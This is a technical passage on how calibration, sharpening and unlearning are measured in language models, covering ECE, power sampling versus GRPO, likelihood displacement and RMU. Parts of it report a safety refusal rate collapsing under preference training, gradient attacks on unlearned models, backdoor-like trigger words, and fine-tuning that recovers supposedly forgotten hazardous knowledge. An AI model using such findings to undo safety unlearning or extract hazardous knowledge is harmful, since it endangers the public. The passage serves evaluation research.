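ECE depends on how the developer groups answers into confidence bins. Suppose a model gets 19 of 20 answers right at 85% confidence and 17 of 20 right at 95%. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.10. With five, they share a bin, the errors cancel and ECE is zero. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so their values aren't directly comparable. The choice of bins can also affect a temperature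 fitted by minimizing ECE. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 to Gemma 3 12B this way, and different bins might have given a different value. Log loss needs no bins, which is a good reason to fit the temperature with it instead.

Small samples inflate ECE because it counts chance gaps in either direction as errors. With n answers in a bin and a true accuracy of p, the average chance gap is about

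0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If p is 80%, the average gap between accuracy and confidence due to chance is 0.10 for ten answers and 0.01 for a thousand. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 100 questions in ten bins would therefore have an ECE of around 0.10, as large as the damage from Edit A or Edit B. A developer can estimate how much of the ECE is due to chance by simulating a calibrated model with the same confidences and number of questions.

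Errors can also cancel across topics, however the bins are chosen. Suppose a model is 80% confident on 100 history questions and 100 biology questions and gets 80% of each right. After an edit, it has the same confidence but gets 60% of the history questions and all of the biology questions right. Overall accuracy is still 80%, ECE is still zero, the Brier score is still 0.16, and log loss and AUROC are unchanged. Only separate results for each topic show that the edit raised accuracy in biology and lowered it in history.

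### Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability of its tokens, how often its sampled answers agree, or the confidence score it outputs when prompted for one. These measures can disagree, so a developer should use the same one before and after an edit and report which one.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of confidence, but they need adjustment for answers of more than one token. Huang and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which depends on the answer's length. Suppose a model is 50% sure of the first token and certain of the rest. It would give that answer half the time, but the geometric mean is 87% for a five-token answer and 95% for a 14-token one. An edit that makes a model reply in full sentences could therefore make it seem more confident.

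Measuring confidence by agreement among samples avoids that problem, but the results can change when the model reasons before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on grade-school math when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned step by step. With reasoning, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers. An edit that only made a model reason for longer could therefore change this kind of calibration.

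Users see a model's stated confidence, which a change of temperature may barely affect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) raised the temperature of RLHF models as far as possible and found that they still preferred confident phrases to hedged ones. Stated confidence also tends to take only a few values, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* notes, so ranking by it produces many ties.

A fitted temperature can be hard to interpret. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treated a reasoning model's stated confidence as a probability and fitted a temperature of about 47.9 on medical questions, which would turn a stated 90% into 51%. The value is this high partly because a stated 100% has infinite log odds, so the researchers had to replace it with a finite value. Their published range implies log odds of about 23, so a single wrong answer stated at 100% adds a very large loss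 unless the temperature is very high. The fitted temperature shows severe overconfidence, but it can't be compared with the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues fitted to token probabilities.

Repairing calibration also doesn't make a weak signal informative. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) used token entropy to predict whether a model's answers to 790 questions were right. Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.182 to 0.021, but the Brier score fell only from 0.285 to 0.247, barely below the 0.25 that results from assigning every answer a probability of 50%. The AUROC was just 0.599, and Platt scaling couldn't raise it because rescaling keeps the answers in the same order.

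### Good calibration doesn't show that an edit was targeted

A model can remain well calibrated after an imprecise edit. In the history and biology example, calibration was perfect before and after an edit that changed the model's knowledge of both subjects. Calibration also doesn't measure behavior that the test questions don't cover. Two models with the same answers and confidences on a trivia test can differ widely in how often they refuse requests or flatter the user.

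Better calibration doesn't show that an edit is targeted either. If a model starts out overconfident, an edit that flattens every output will improve its calibration, even though the change is global. Setting the temperature to 2.5, as Kadavath and colleagues did, is one such change.

Worse calibration also doesn't show that an edit was global. An edit that sharpened only the answers to medical questions would raise ECE over all questions, and so would an edit that mildly sharpened every answer. After the medical edit, a single temperature fitted to all the questions would leave the model overconfident about medicine and underconfident about everything else. Fitting a separate temperature for each topic, as in the earlier example of flattening confined to biology, would show which topics had changed.

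## Fine-tuning: new behavior or a sharper version of the old

Fine-tuning can raise a model's test score by teaching it something new or by sharpening, which makes the model give the answers it already favored more often. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time and otherwise makes many different mistakes. If it always gave its most common answer, it would be right every time without having learned anything new. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from sharpening, and testing this requires a definition of sharpening that covers whole answers as well as single tokens.

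### Sharpening whole answers

Let p(y) be the probability that a model gives the complete answer y. The power distribution raises each of these probabilities to an exponent α greater than 1 and renormalizes:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α,

where the sum covers every possible answer. This is what a temperature of 1/α would do if each complete answer were a single token. It is a global change, because the same exponent applies to every prompt.

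Lowering the temperature token by token has a different effect. In an example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), a model writes two-token answers, and α is 2.

| Answer | Original | Power distribution | Temperature of 0.5 at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
| ba | 28% | 22.4% | 30.9% |
| bb | 28% | 22.4% | 30.9% |

The power distribution squares the three probabilities and divides each by the sum of the squares, which makes the most likely answer more likely. The lower temperature changes only the first token's probabilities, where b leads a by 56% to 44%. Squaring widens that lead to 62% against 38%, so the most likely complete answer, which starts with a, becomes less likely.

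Ji and colleagues show that the power distribution equals the low-temperature one with each token's weight multiplied by a look-ahead factor, Σ p(rest)^α, summed over all the ways the answer could continue. Here the factor is 1² = 1 for a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b, which is enough to put a ahead. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that the gap between the two distributions depends only on how spread out each token's continuations are. Sharpening whole answers can therefore, on its own, reverse the order of two next tokens. A developer who fitted a single temperature to the tokens would find a residual and might mistake it for a targeted effect.

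Sharpening doesn't always help accuracy. If P is the probability of a correct answer, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, show that

dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. Accuracy falls wherever the model finds its mistakes more plausible. On 20 competition math problems, the best exponent varied widely. One problem was already solved every time at α = 2, while another reached its highest accuracy only at 16.

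### Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. GRPO, a standard algorithm for this, scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. If this training only sharpens the base model, sampling from the base model's power distribution should work about as well.

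Karan and Du tested this with a sampler that drafts part of an answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version according to its probability under p^α, with α set to 4. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 (competition math), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
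|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model at low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model with power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO on math problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain, and low temperature alone recovered 67%. None of this gain can come from new knowledge, because the base model's weights stayed the same and the sampler had no access to correct answers. But the comparison doesn't control for compute, since power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du also chose α for accuracy rather than to match GRPO's sharpness. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence because GRPO had made that model worse.

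Training that only lowers entropy also raises scores. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for low entropy in their own predictions, without using the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems. Rewarding only correct formatting raised the scores to 77.4% and 15.6%, so formatting explains less than a third of either gain.

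However, they trained on the test questions for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, the entropy reward beat the formatting reward for only three of six models, and only one model gained more than 1.1 points over its starting score. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that training on a single unlabeled example can match reinforcement learning. These results show that a model can improve without any information about which answers are correct. But because training changes the weights, the results don't show that lowering the temperature would have worked equally well.

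The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 51%.

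Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models did better with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a math test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained models solved. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the models' solutions to problems they rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for most of them. A model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, so the test can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

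They also tested whether lower entropy explained the loss by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts, so a simple change of temperature doesn't explain all of the narrowing.

Other training may give different results. According to Tomihari and Sato, Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning could beat base models even over many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training can't progress on problems the model never solves, because it has no successful attempts to reinforce, and that it needs some outside structure to get started.

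### Favoring likely answers or correct ones

Even if a trained model gives only answers that its base model could have given, it may have done more than sharpen. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its base. Tomihari and Sato give the ideal result as

p(y) × e^(r(y)/β), renormalized,

where r(y) is the reward. If the reward is the answer's own log-probability, this is exactly the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. But if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor, however unlikely the answer was.

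In the two-token example, suppose only "ba" is correct and β is 0.5. Training on correctness raises "ba" from 28% to 74%, while the power distribution lowers it to 22%. Neither produces an answer the base model couldn't give. The results over many attempts therefore support the claim that training stays within the base model's range, but they don't show that it merely favors answers that were already likely.

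### Evidence against simple sharpening

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with GRPO on three base models, with the same limit on answer length. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. The last column shows a hybrid, where the base model writes the answer but uses the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ.

| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO | Hybrid |
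|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% | 57.5% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of GRPO's gain. This disagrees with Karan and Du's result partly because Zhang and colleagues' baseline already included some sharpening, since it used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens. But when Karan and Du's math model is measured from its low-temperature score, power sampling still recovered 61% of the remaining gain. Differences between the base models or their training may explain the rest of the disagreement.

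Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on the harder AIME problems. Qwen3-8B scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems with power sampling, compared with 20.0% with ordinary sampling and 26.7% after GRPO. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of answers that never reached a conclusion, from 12.2% to 22.4%.

The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model but achieved much of the gain. On 120 AIME problems, it raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% after GRPO. A change of temperature couldn't have made the two models' top tokens differ, but sharpening the distribution over whole answers could explain some of the differences, as in the two-token example. The trained model also affected more than 4% of the text, because each borrowed token influences everything that follows. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

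Part of the gain came from a global habit. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same on every problem recovered 35% of the gain. The tokens borrowed later added another 5.2 points. Zhang and colleagues tested whether simply committing to one choice explained this by using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement. That scored 3.7 points below the hybrid, so the trained model's particular choices mattered.

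Simple rules didn't reproduce those choices. Adding a constant 2 or 4 to the logit of "Re", a token the trained model uses in reflective passages, left the success rate at about 8.5%. Forcing "Wait" after certain section headers lowered it to 4.5%. The trained model's later choices evidently depend on context in a way that adding a constant can't reproduce.

### Do the samplers really sharpen?

Poor results from power sampling count against the sharpening explanation only if the sampler reaches the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that current samplers don't reach it with realistic amounts of compute. At high α, Karan and Du's sampler mostly moves to more likely answers and then gets stuck. A faster sampler that develops 64 drafts in parallel had the equivalent of only about eight useful drafts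 left after 64 tokens.

Talwar and colleagues compared the faster sampler with a simple selection rule that generates 16 drafts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this rule and 70.6% with the sampler, compared with 63.1% at low temperature and 39.0% with ordinary sampling. Controlling for the benefit of picking likely answers therefore removes almost all of the sampler's advantage.

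Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned directly toward the power distribution scored 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini gained 1.9 points on MATH-500 and nothing on GPQA. The base version of Qwen collapsed into very short answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which tends to be higher for short answers.

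Mild sharpening (α = 1.5) increased the number of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved over many attempts. Pass@k can therefore rise without a new ability, and a drop in pass@k does not prove pure sharpening.

These experiments didn't include a model trained on correct answers, so they don't settle what reinforcement learning does, but they weaken both sides' evidence from power sampling. Karan and Du's success may show the value of selecting likely answers, and the failure Zhang and colleagues observed may come from the sampler rather than the power distribution. The hybrid experiment doesn't depend on the sampler, so it is better evidence that GRPO does more than lower the temperature.

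### Where the probability goes when training pushes an answer down

Many kinds of fine-tuning lower the probability of unwanted answers, and that probability has to go somewhere. Suppose a model can answer "Yes", "No" or "Never", and a training step of size η lowers the log-probability of "Never". If each answer has its own adjustable logit, the logits change by

- −η(1 − p) for "Never", where p is its probability
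- +ηp for each other answer, where p is that answer's probability.

The most likely answer gets the largest boost, so its lead over the others grows. The table shows this step with η = 1, along with two versions of a step that trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never".

| | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Push "Never" down | 80.6% | 18.3% | 1.1% |
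| Prefer "No" to "Never", with independent logits | 50.1% | 48.6% | 1.3% |
| Prefer "No" to "Never", with shared features | 87.6% | 11.5% | 0.8% |

Lowering the probability of "Never" freed only 3.9 percentage points, but "Yes" gained 10.6 because "No" also lost probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and used it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely.

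If logits were independent, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" would always make "No" more likely. But in a real network, answers share features. Suppose the rows of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into logits, are (−2, 0) for "Yes", (2, 1) for "No" and (2, 2) for "Never", where the first number represents negation and the second emphasis. Training moves the activation along the "No" row minus the "Never" row, which is (0, −1). This lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and leaves that of "Yes" unchanged. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" also becomes more likely relative to both.

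In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred answer. They trained small models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. Displacement can also be harmless. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of a preferred "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely. Adding up the probabilities of all spellings of each answer would distinguish these cases.

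The same effect damaged a safety edit when Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. According to their theory, displacement is worst when the preferred and rejected answers have similar internal representations. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers from the training data prevented the fall, and worked better than adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers. A developer who tracked only the logit difference between the two answers would have missed the problem, because that difference can improve while both answers become less likely.

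Later experiments found squeezing in other settings. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports that during DPO, the preferred and rejected programs both became less likely while the model's top answer became more likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the effect in image-and-text models to rejected answers that are too easy to tell from good ones. *SPS* (2026) argues that squeezing also limits exploration in reinforcement learning.

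Its role there is uncertain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the training signals that make answers more likely from those that make them less likely, and measured whether each moved the model toward the answers it would eventually give. When training used only the lowering signal, that signal consistently moved the model toward those answers. In GRPO and a related algorithm, PPO, the lowering signal mostly opposed the raising one, which may help the model keep exploring. In DPO, the lowering signal moved the model toward its eventual answers only late in training, and only on prompts from a different dataset. The single-step calculation is correct, but it doesn't predict the result of a whole training run that also rewards good answers.

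### A base model sharpened to equal entropy

To claim that fine-tuning added a behavior, a developer should compare the fine-tuned model with a base model that is equally sharp:

1. Measure the fine-tuned model's average entropy per token on prompts similar to the test questions but not among them.
2. Lower the base model's temperature until its average entropy on those prompts is the same.
3. Compare the two models on the test, both on one attempt and over many.

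None of the reinforcement learning experiments above does this. Yue and colleagues came closest, but they raised the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy, which tests whether sharpening explains the problems the trained model could no longer solve, not the accuracy it gained. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' earlier comparison of two fine-tuning methods, matching entropy closed nearly half the gap in math scores. This check is especially important for reinforcement learning and DPO because both can worsen calibration, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found for Qwen3-4B.

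The developer has to decide whether to match entropy per token or over whole answers. At 0.3 bits per token, a 600-token answer has a total entropy of 180 bits and a 1,200-token answer has 360, so two models can be equally sharp per token but not over whole answers. Matching whole answers would require sampling from the power distribution, which current samplers don't do reliably. A practical substitute is to add a second comparison, in which the developer samples several drafts from the base model and keeps the most likely one. For yes/no tasks, the developer also has to fit a constant for each answer to the base model, because post-training can change answer bias.

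A gain that remains after these comparisons could still come from a fixed habit, such as formatting or a standard opening. The developer can test for formatting with a model trained only on format, as Prabhudesai and colleagues did, and for an opening by making the base model begin its answers with it. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with "Alright", it recovered a third of the trained model's gain, which they might otherwise have credited to the trained model's reasoning.

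## Unlearning and the loss of confidence

After unlearning, a model's score on four-option questions about the removed material may fall to 25%, the level of random guessing. The model may have lost the knowledge, kept it but stopped expressing it, or become unsure of its answers on every subject. A different test distinguishes each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Test | Expected result |
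|---|---|---|
| Knowledge lost, or kept but not expressed | Fine-tune the model briefly on unrelated text, then ask again | Accuracy returns only if the model kept the knowledge |
| Knowledge kept but not expressed, or general uncertainty | Measure entropy on unrelated questions before and after unlearning | Entropy rises only if the uncertainty is general |
| Knowledge lost, or general uncertainty | Score the top-ranked answer instead of a sampled one | Accuracy returns only if the edit merely flattened the output |

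Suppose a model samples the correct answer 87% of the time and the three wrong ones equally often. Dividing every logit by 10 cuts the correct answer's share to 31%, close to chance, but doesn't change a score based on top-ranked answers. Wider damage can lower that score too, as when gradient ascent took Zephyr-7B to about 24% on both WMDP and MMLU, but testing the model on unrelated questions will expose the damage.

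### How RMU works

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is a widely used method that the creators of WMDP introduced in 2024. It makes the model's activations on hazardous text useless to later layers:

1. Choose a layer and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout training.
2. Run hazardous text through the model and pull its activations at that layer toward cu, where the number c sets the target's length.
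3. Run ordinary text through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and keep the two sets of activations close together.

With h for the model's activation and h₀ for the frozen copy's, the loss is

average over forget set of ‖h(x) − cu‖² + α × average over retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

No answers, right or wrong, appear in this loss, so any effect on answers or confidence comes from how later layers react to cu.

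In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on WMDP's biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on its cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

### Does RMU lower confidence?

To explain the result, Dang and colleagues assumed that unlearning works almost perfectly, so that the activation for every token of a forget prompt is cu + ε, where ε is small random noise with variance η in each direction. Let g stand for all the later layers, J for the matrix of its derivatives at cu, and W for the unembedding matrix. The logits are then approximately

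W g(cu) + W J ε,

which follow a normal distribution with mean W g(cu) and covariance η W J Jᵀ Wᵀ. They interpret this randomness as low confidence.

But the derivation shows only that the logits hardly depend on the prompt. If W g(cu) had one very large entry, the model would produce the same token with near certainty on every forget prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that very strong steering has a similar effect, although RMU is trained to confine it to the forget set. Whether the output is flat depends on how the later layers respond to cu, so the claim about confidence has to be checked by measurement.

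That measurement recorded the largest logit at each step as the model generated 30 tokens in answer to each of 3,260 WMDP questions. After RMU, these maximum logits were generally lower and more tightly clustered. This suggests lower confidence, but the maximum logit is an unreliable measure of it, because all the logits can fall by the same amount without changing the probabilities. Entropy would avoid this problem. All the questions also came from the domains RMU was meant to remove, so the experiment could not show whether confidence had fallen elsewhere. The small drop in MMLU score doesn't settle that either, because flattening the output distribution lowers confidence without changing which answer ranks first.

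A larger target length c lowered WMDP accuracy faster but also reduced MMLU accuracy more. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but mostly failed at later layers, where activations were already longer than the target and training barely changed them. A variant that set the target length to five times each activation's original length worked at most layers. At layer 7, it lowered accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, with MMLU at 55.0%.

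The same assumption explains why RMU resists a common attack, which uses gradients to search for extra words that make a model answer a hazardous question. If every wording leads to nearly the same activation, the gradients are close to zero and give little information about which words to add. It is therefore only weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge when such an attack fails.

### Collapsing different prompts to one point

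Later work has described more exactly what RMU does to activations. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split its forget loss into two parts. For m activations with mean h̄,

(1/m) Σ ‖h_j − cu‖² = ‖h̄ − cu‖² + (1/m) Σ ‖h_j − h̄‖².

The first part of the loss is the squared distance from the mean activation to the target, and the second is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. In one dimension, suppose two prompts have activations of 1 and 5 and the target is 6. The loss is 13, of which 9 comes from the first part and 4 from the second. Moving both activations up by 3 removes the 9 but leaves the prompts as easy to tell apart as before, because removing the 4 requires making the two activations equal.

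Shkabrii and colleagues give the example of a model that should forget that a writer's father was a florist and her mother a game developer. If RMU sends the prompts about each parent to the same point, the later layers can't distinguish the parents, so the model must name the same job for both or give no answer.

Their own method, PINT, requires only that the final activations carry no statistical information about the next token. The model may then call one parent an actor and the other a literature professor. They prove that

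(share of forget-set tokens predicted correctly) − (share expected from guessing) ≤ C√D,

where D measures the dependence between activations and next tokens, and C is small when similar activations lead to the same prediction. Entropy does not appear in this bound. A model can therefore forget completely and still be confident, so low confidence is not a necessary sign of forgetting.

They also prove that D is small whenever RMU's forget loss is small. Collapse is therefore one way to remove the information, but it is more drastic than necessary.

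### Aiming for uncertainty and merely causing it

Some unlearning methods train directly for high entropy. One of the simplest replaces the correct answers in the forget set with random ones. If each of k answers is equally likely to serve as the label, the average loss is

−(1/k) Σ log p_i,

which is lowest when the model gives every answer the same probability. Gradient ascent aims only to make the correct answer less likely. The table shows two possible results for a question with four options.

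| | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Entropy (bits) | Loss on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85% | 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Equal probabilities | 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| One wrong answer dominates | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 | 4.61 |

Training on random labels pushes a model toward equal probabilities. Gradient ascent tends to make the model more certain than it was before unlearning, and the squeezing effect can contribute by moving probability to the most likely of the other answers. RMU sets no target for entropy. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) still classify both RMU and entropy-based methods as obfuscation, because both make a model uninformative on chosen inputs without making it match a model that never saw the data.

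Training a model to be uncertain about the forget set doesn't confine the uncertainty to that set. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used random labels to carry out 100 successive removal requests on Yi-6B, with no loss term to protect other knowledge. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 0.4% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 0.7% on the retain set.

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, used unlearning to make a less certain copy of a model. They wanted to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether its answer is right. Such a probe needs examples of uncertainty, which are scarce when a model answers nearly all the available questions correctly. They trained the probe on the copy using easy science and common-sense questions, then applied it to the original model on hard questions.

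The researchers chose gradient ascent because methods that keep a model close to the original raised its uncertainty only modestly. This suggests that such constrained methods would cause less loss of confidence, though perhaps also less forgetting.

The probes trained on unlearned copies had better Brier scores than ordinary probes in 10 of 12 comparisons, mainly because they were better calibrated. They were better at separating right from wrong answers in only four. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, with probes reading the activations after the answer, calibration error fell from 0.551 to 0.306, but AUROC also fell, from 0.685 to 0.532. The gain therefore looks more like a general reduction in confidence than an improvement in detecting wrong answers.

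The researchers also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network without targeting any subject. It gave the best Brier score in 9 of the 12 comparisons, so forgetting specific material was evidently not what made the artificial uncertainty useful.

### When a flat output is the right result

A flat output is the intended result when the developer wants a model to know nothing useful about a subject and the possible answers would seem equally plausible to someone without that knowledge. WMDP's target of 25% is based on this idea. But a model can also score 25% without a flat output, by confidently picking answers at random.

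For other purposes, a flat output is a mistake. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) points out that a model retrained without certain examples may still get them right by generalizing from similar ones. A model retrained without two pictures of circles will still recognize circles if many others remain in the training data. Making the edited model unsure about circles would therefore remove more than the two pictures taught it. The goal here is to match the retrained model's confidence on each question, whether high or low.

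Fitting a separate temperature to each subject, as in the earlier biology example, shows whether a loss of confidence is limited to the forget set. If it is, the effective temperature should stay close to 1 on neighboring and unrelated subjects.

The unrelated questions should include some that contain words from the forget set. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that a single such word in an otherwise harmless question can make an unlearned model misbehave. A test without those words would miss this problem. They compare the word to a backdoor trigger, because training has linked it to the disrupted activations. To reduce the problem, they add small random noise to the model's activations on retain-set text during unlearning, which makes the model less sensitive to such disturbances.

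### Evaluations that measure confidence

A model may stop affirming a fact but keep other facts that imply it. To test for this, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, asked two models about individual facts with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and corrected the probabilities with a temperature fitted on 740 true and false statements. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it chose "Yes" with an entropy of at most 1 bit. Another language model then rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer each removed fact from the known facts linked to it. The more this rating fell, the more effective they considered the unlearning.

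Including the linked facts reduced measured effectiveness by more than 30% in over half the cases. In one example, the models had to forget that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The table gives the entropies of that fact and of two others that helped the judge infer it.

| Fact | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| B+H Architects created Brookfield Place | 0.252 | 1.127 |
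| B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties | 0.134 | 0.512 |
| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.110 | 0.441 |

All three entropies roughly quadrupled, which suggests that part of the change was shared. If "Yes" remained the top answer and the other two options split the remaining probability equally, a temperature of about 1.6 would account for both linked facts but would raise the target's entropy to only about 0.70 bits. In that case, unlearning affected the target more than its neighbors, but a shared loss of confidence explains much of the rise. Testing facts on other subjects would show how far that loss spread.

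Another of their results looks like answer bias. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other facts. When the training examples used the same "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" format as the test, effectiveness reached 0.904 out of 1, even with linked facts included. But the model gave its original answer to only 17.5% of questions about neighboring facts. The training had penalized "Yes" on the removed facts, so it probably made "Yes" less likely on any question in that format. The score on MMLU, which uses a different format, fell only from 63.3% to 62.7%.

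Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, applied the same idea to larger models and to facts from the Harry Potter books. Before scoring any knowledge, they fitted temperatures of 1.6 for Qwen3.5-27B and 1.3 for Gemma-4-31B. This cut Qwen's calibration error from 0.144 to 0.062, while Gemma's hardly changed, from 0.077 to 0.075. They then looked for chains of facts that imply a removed fact and took the confidence of the weakest fact in each chain. If every answer in the chain stays correct, its forgetting score is

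1 − (confidence after unlearning / confidence before).

A chain with a wrong answer scores 1.

Correcting the original model's confidence makes the baseline more accurate, but it can't remove a general drop in confidence that unlearning causes later. If unlearning lowered confidence in every fact from 95% to 60% without changing any answer, each chain would score 1 − 0.60/0.95 = 0.37. Fitting a second temperature on unrelated facts after unlearning would correct for this.

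Their results also show why a forgetting score needs controls. Gradient ascent on the target facts and all the supporting facts they had found gave Gemma a perfect forgetting score of 1.000, but the model no longer gave its original answer to any question about neighboring facts, and its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 81.4% to zero. Its MMLU score fell only from 76.0% to 73.8%. When they removed just enough supporting facts to break every chain, the forgetting score was 0.690, and the model kept 90.5% of its answers about neighboring facts and scored 69.8% on the reasoning tasks.

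### What quick recovery shows

If a model quickly regains "forgotten" knowledge, unlearning may only have hidden it. Xu and colleagues tested this by briefly fine-tuning unlearned models and measuring how much accuracy they recovered. After the 100 requests with random labels, fine-tuning Yi-6B on the forget set raised its accuracy on that set from 0.4% to 80.5%, slightly above the original 78.9%. Accuracy on the retain set rose from 0.7% to 65.3%, almost exactly its original level.

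The recovery on the retain set is stronger evidence than the recovery on the forget set. The fine-tuning data did not include the retain set, so most of the model's knowledge of it must have survived in the weights. But fine-tuning could have taught the model the forget set again. To check this, a developer has to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw the forget set. If that model learns the material just as quickly, the recovery doesn't show that the unlearned model had kept any of it.

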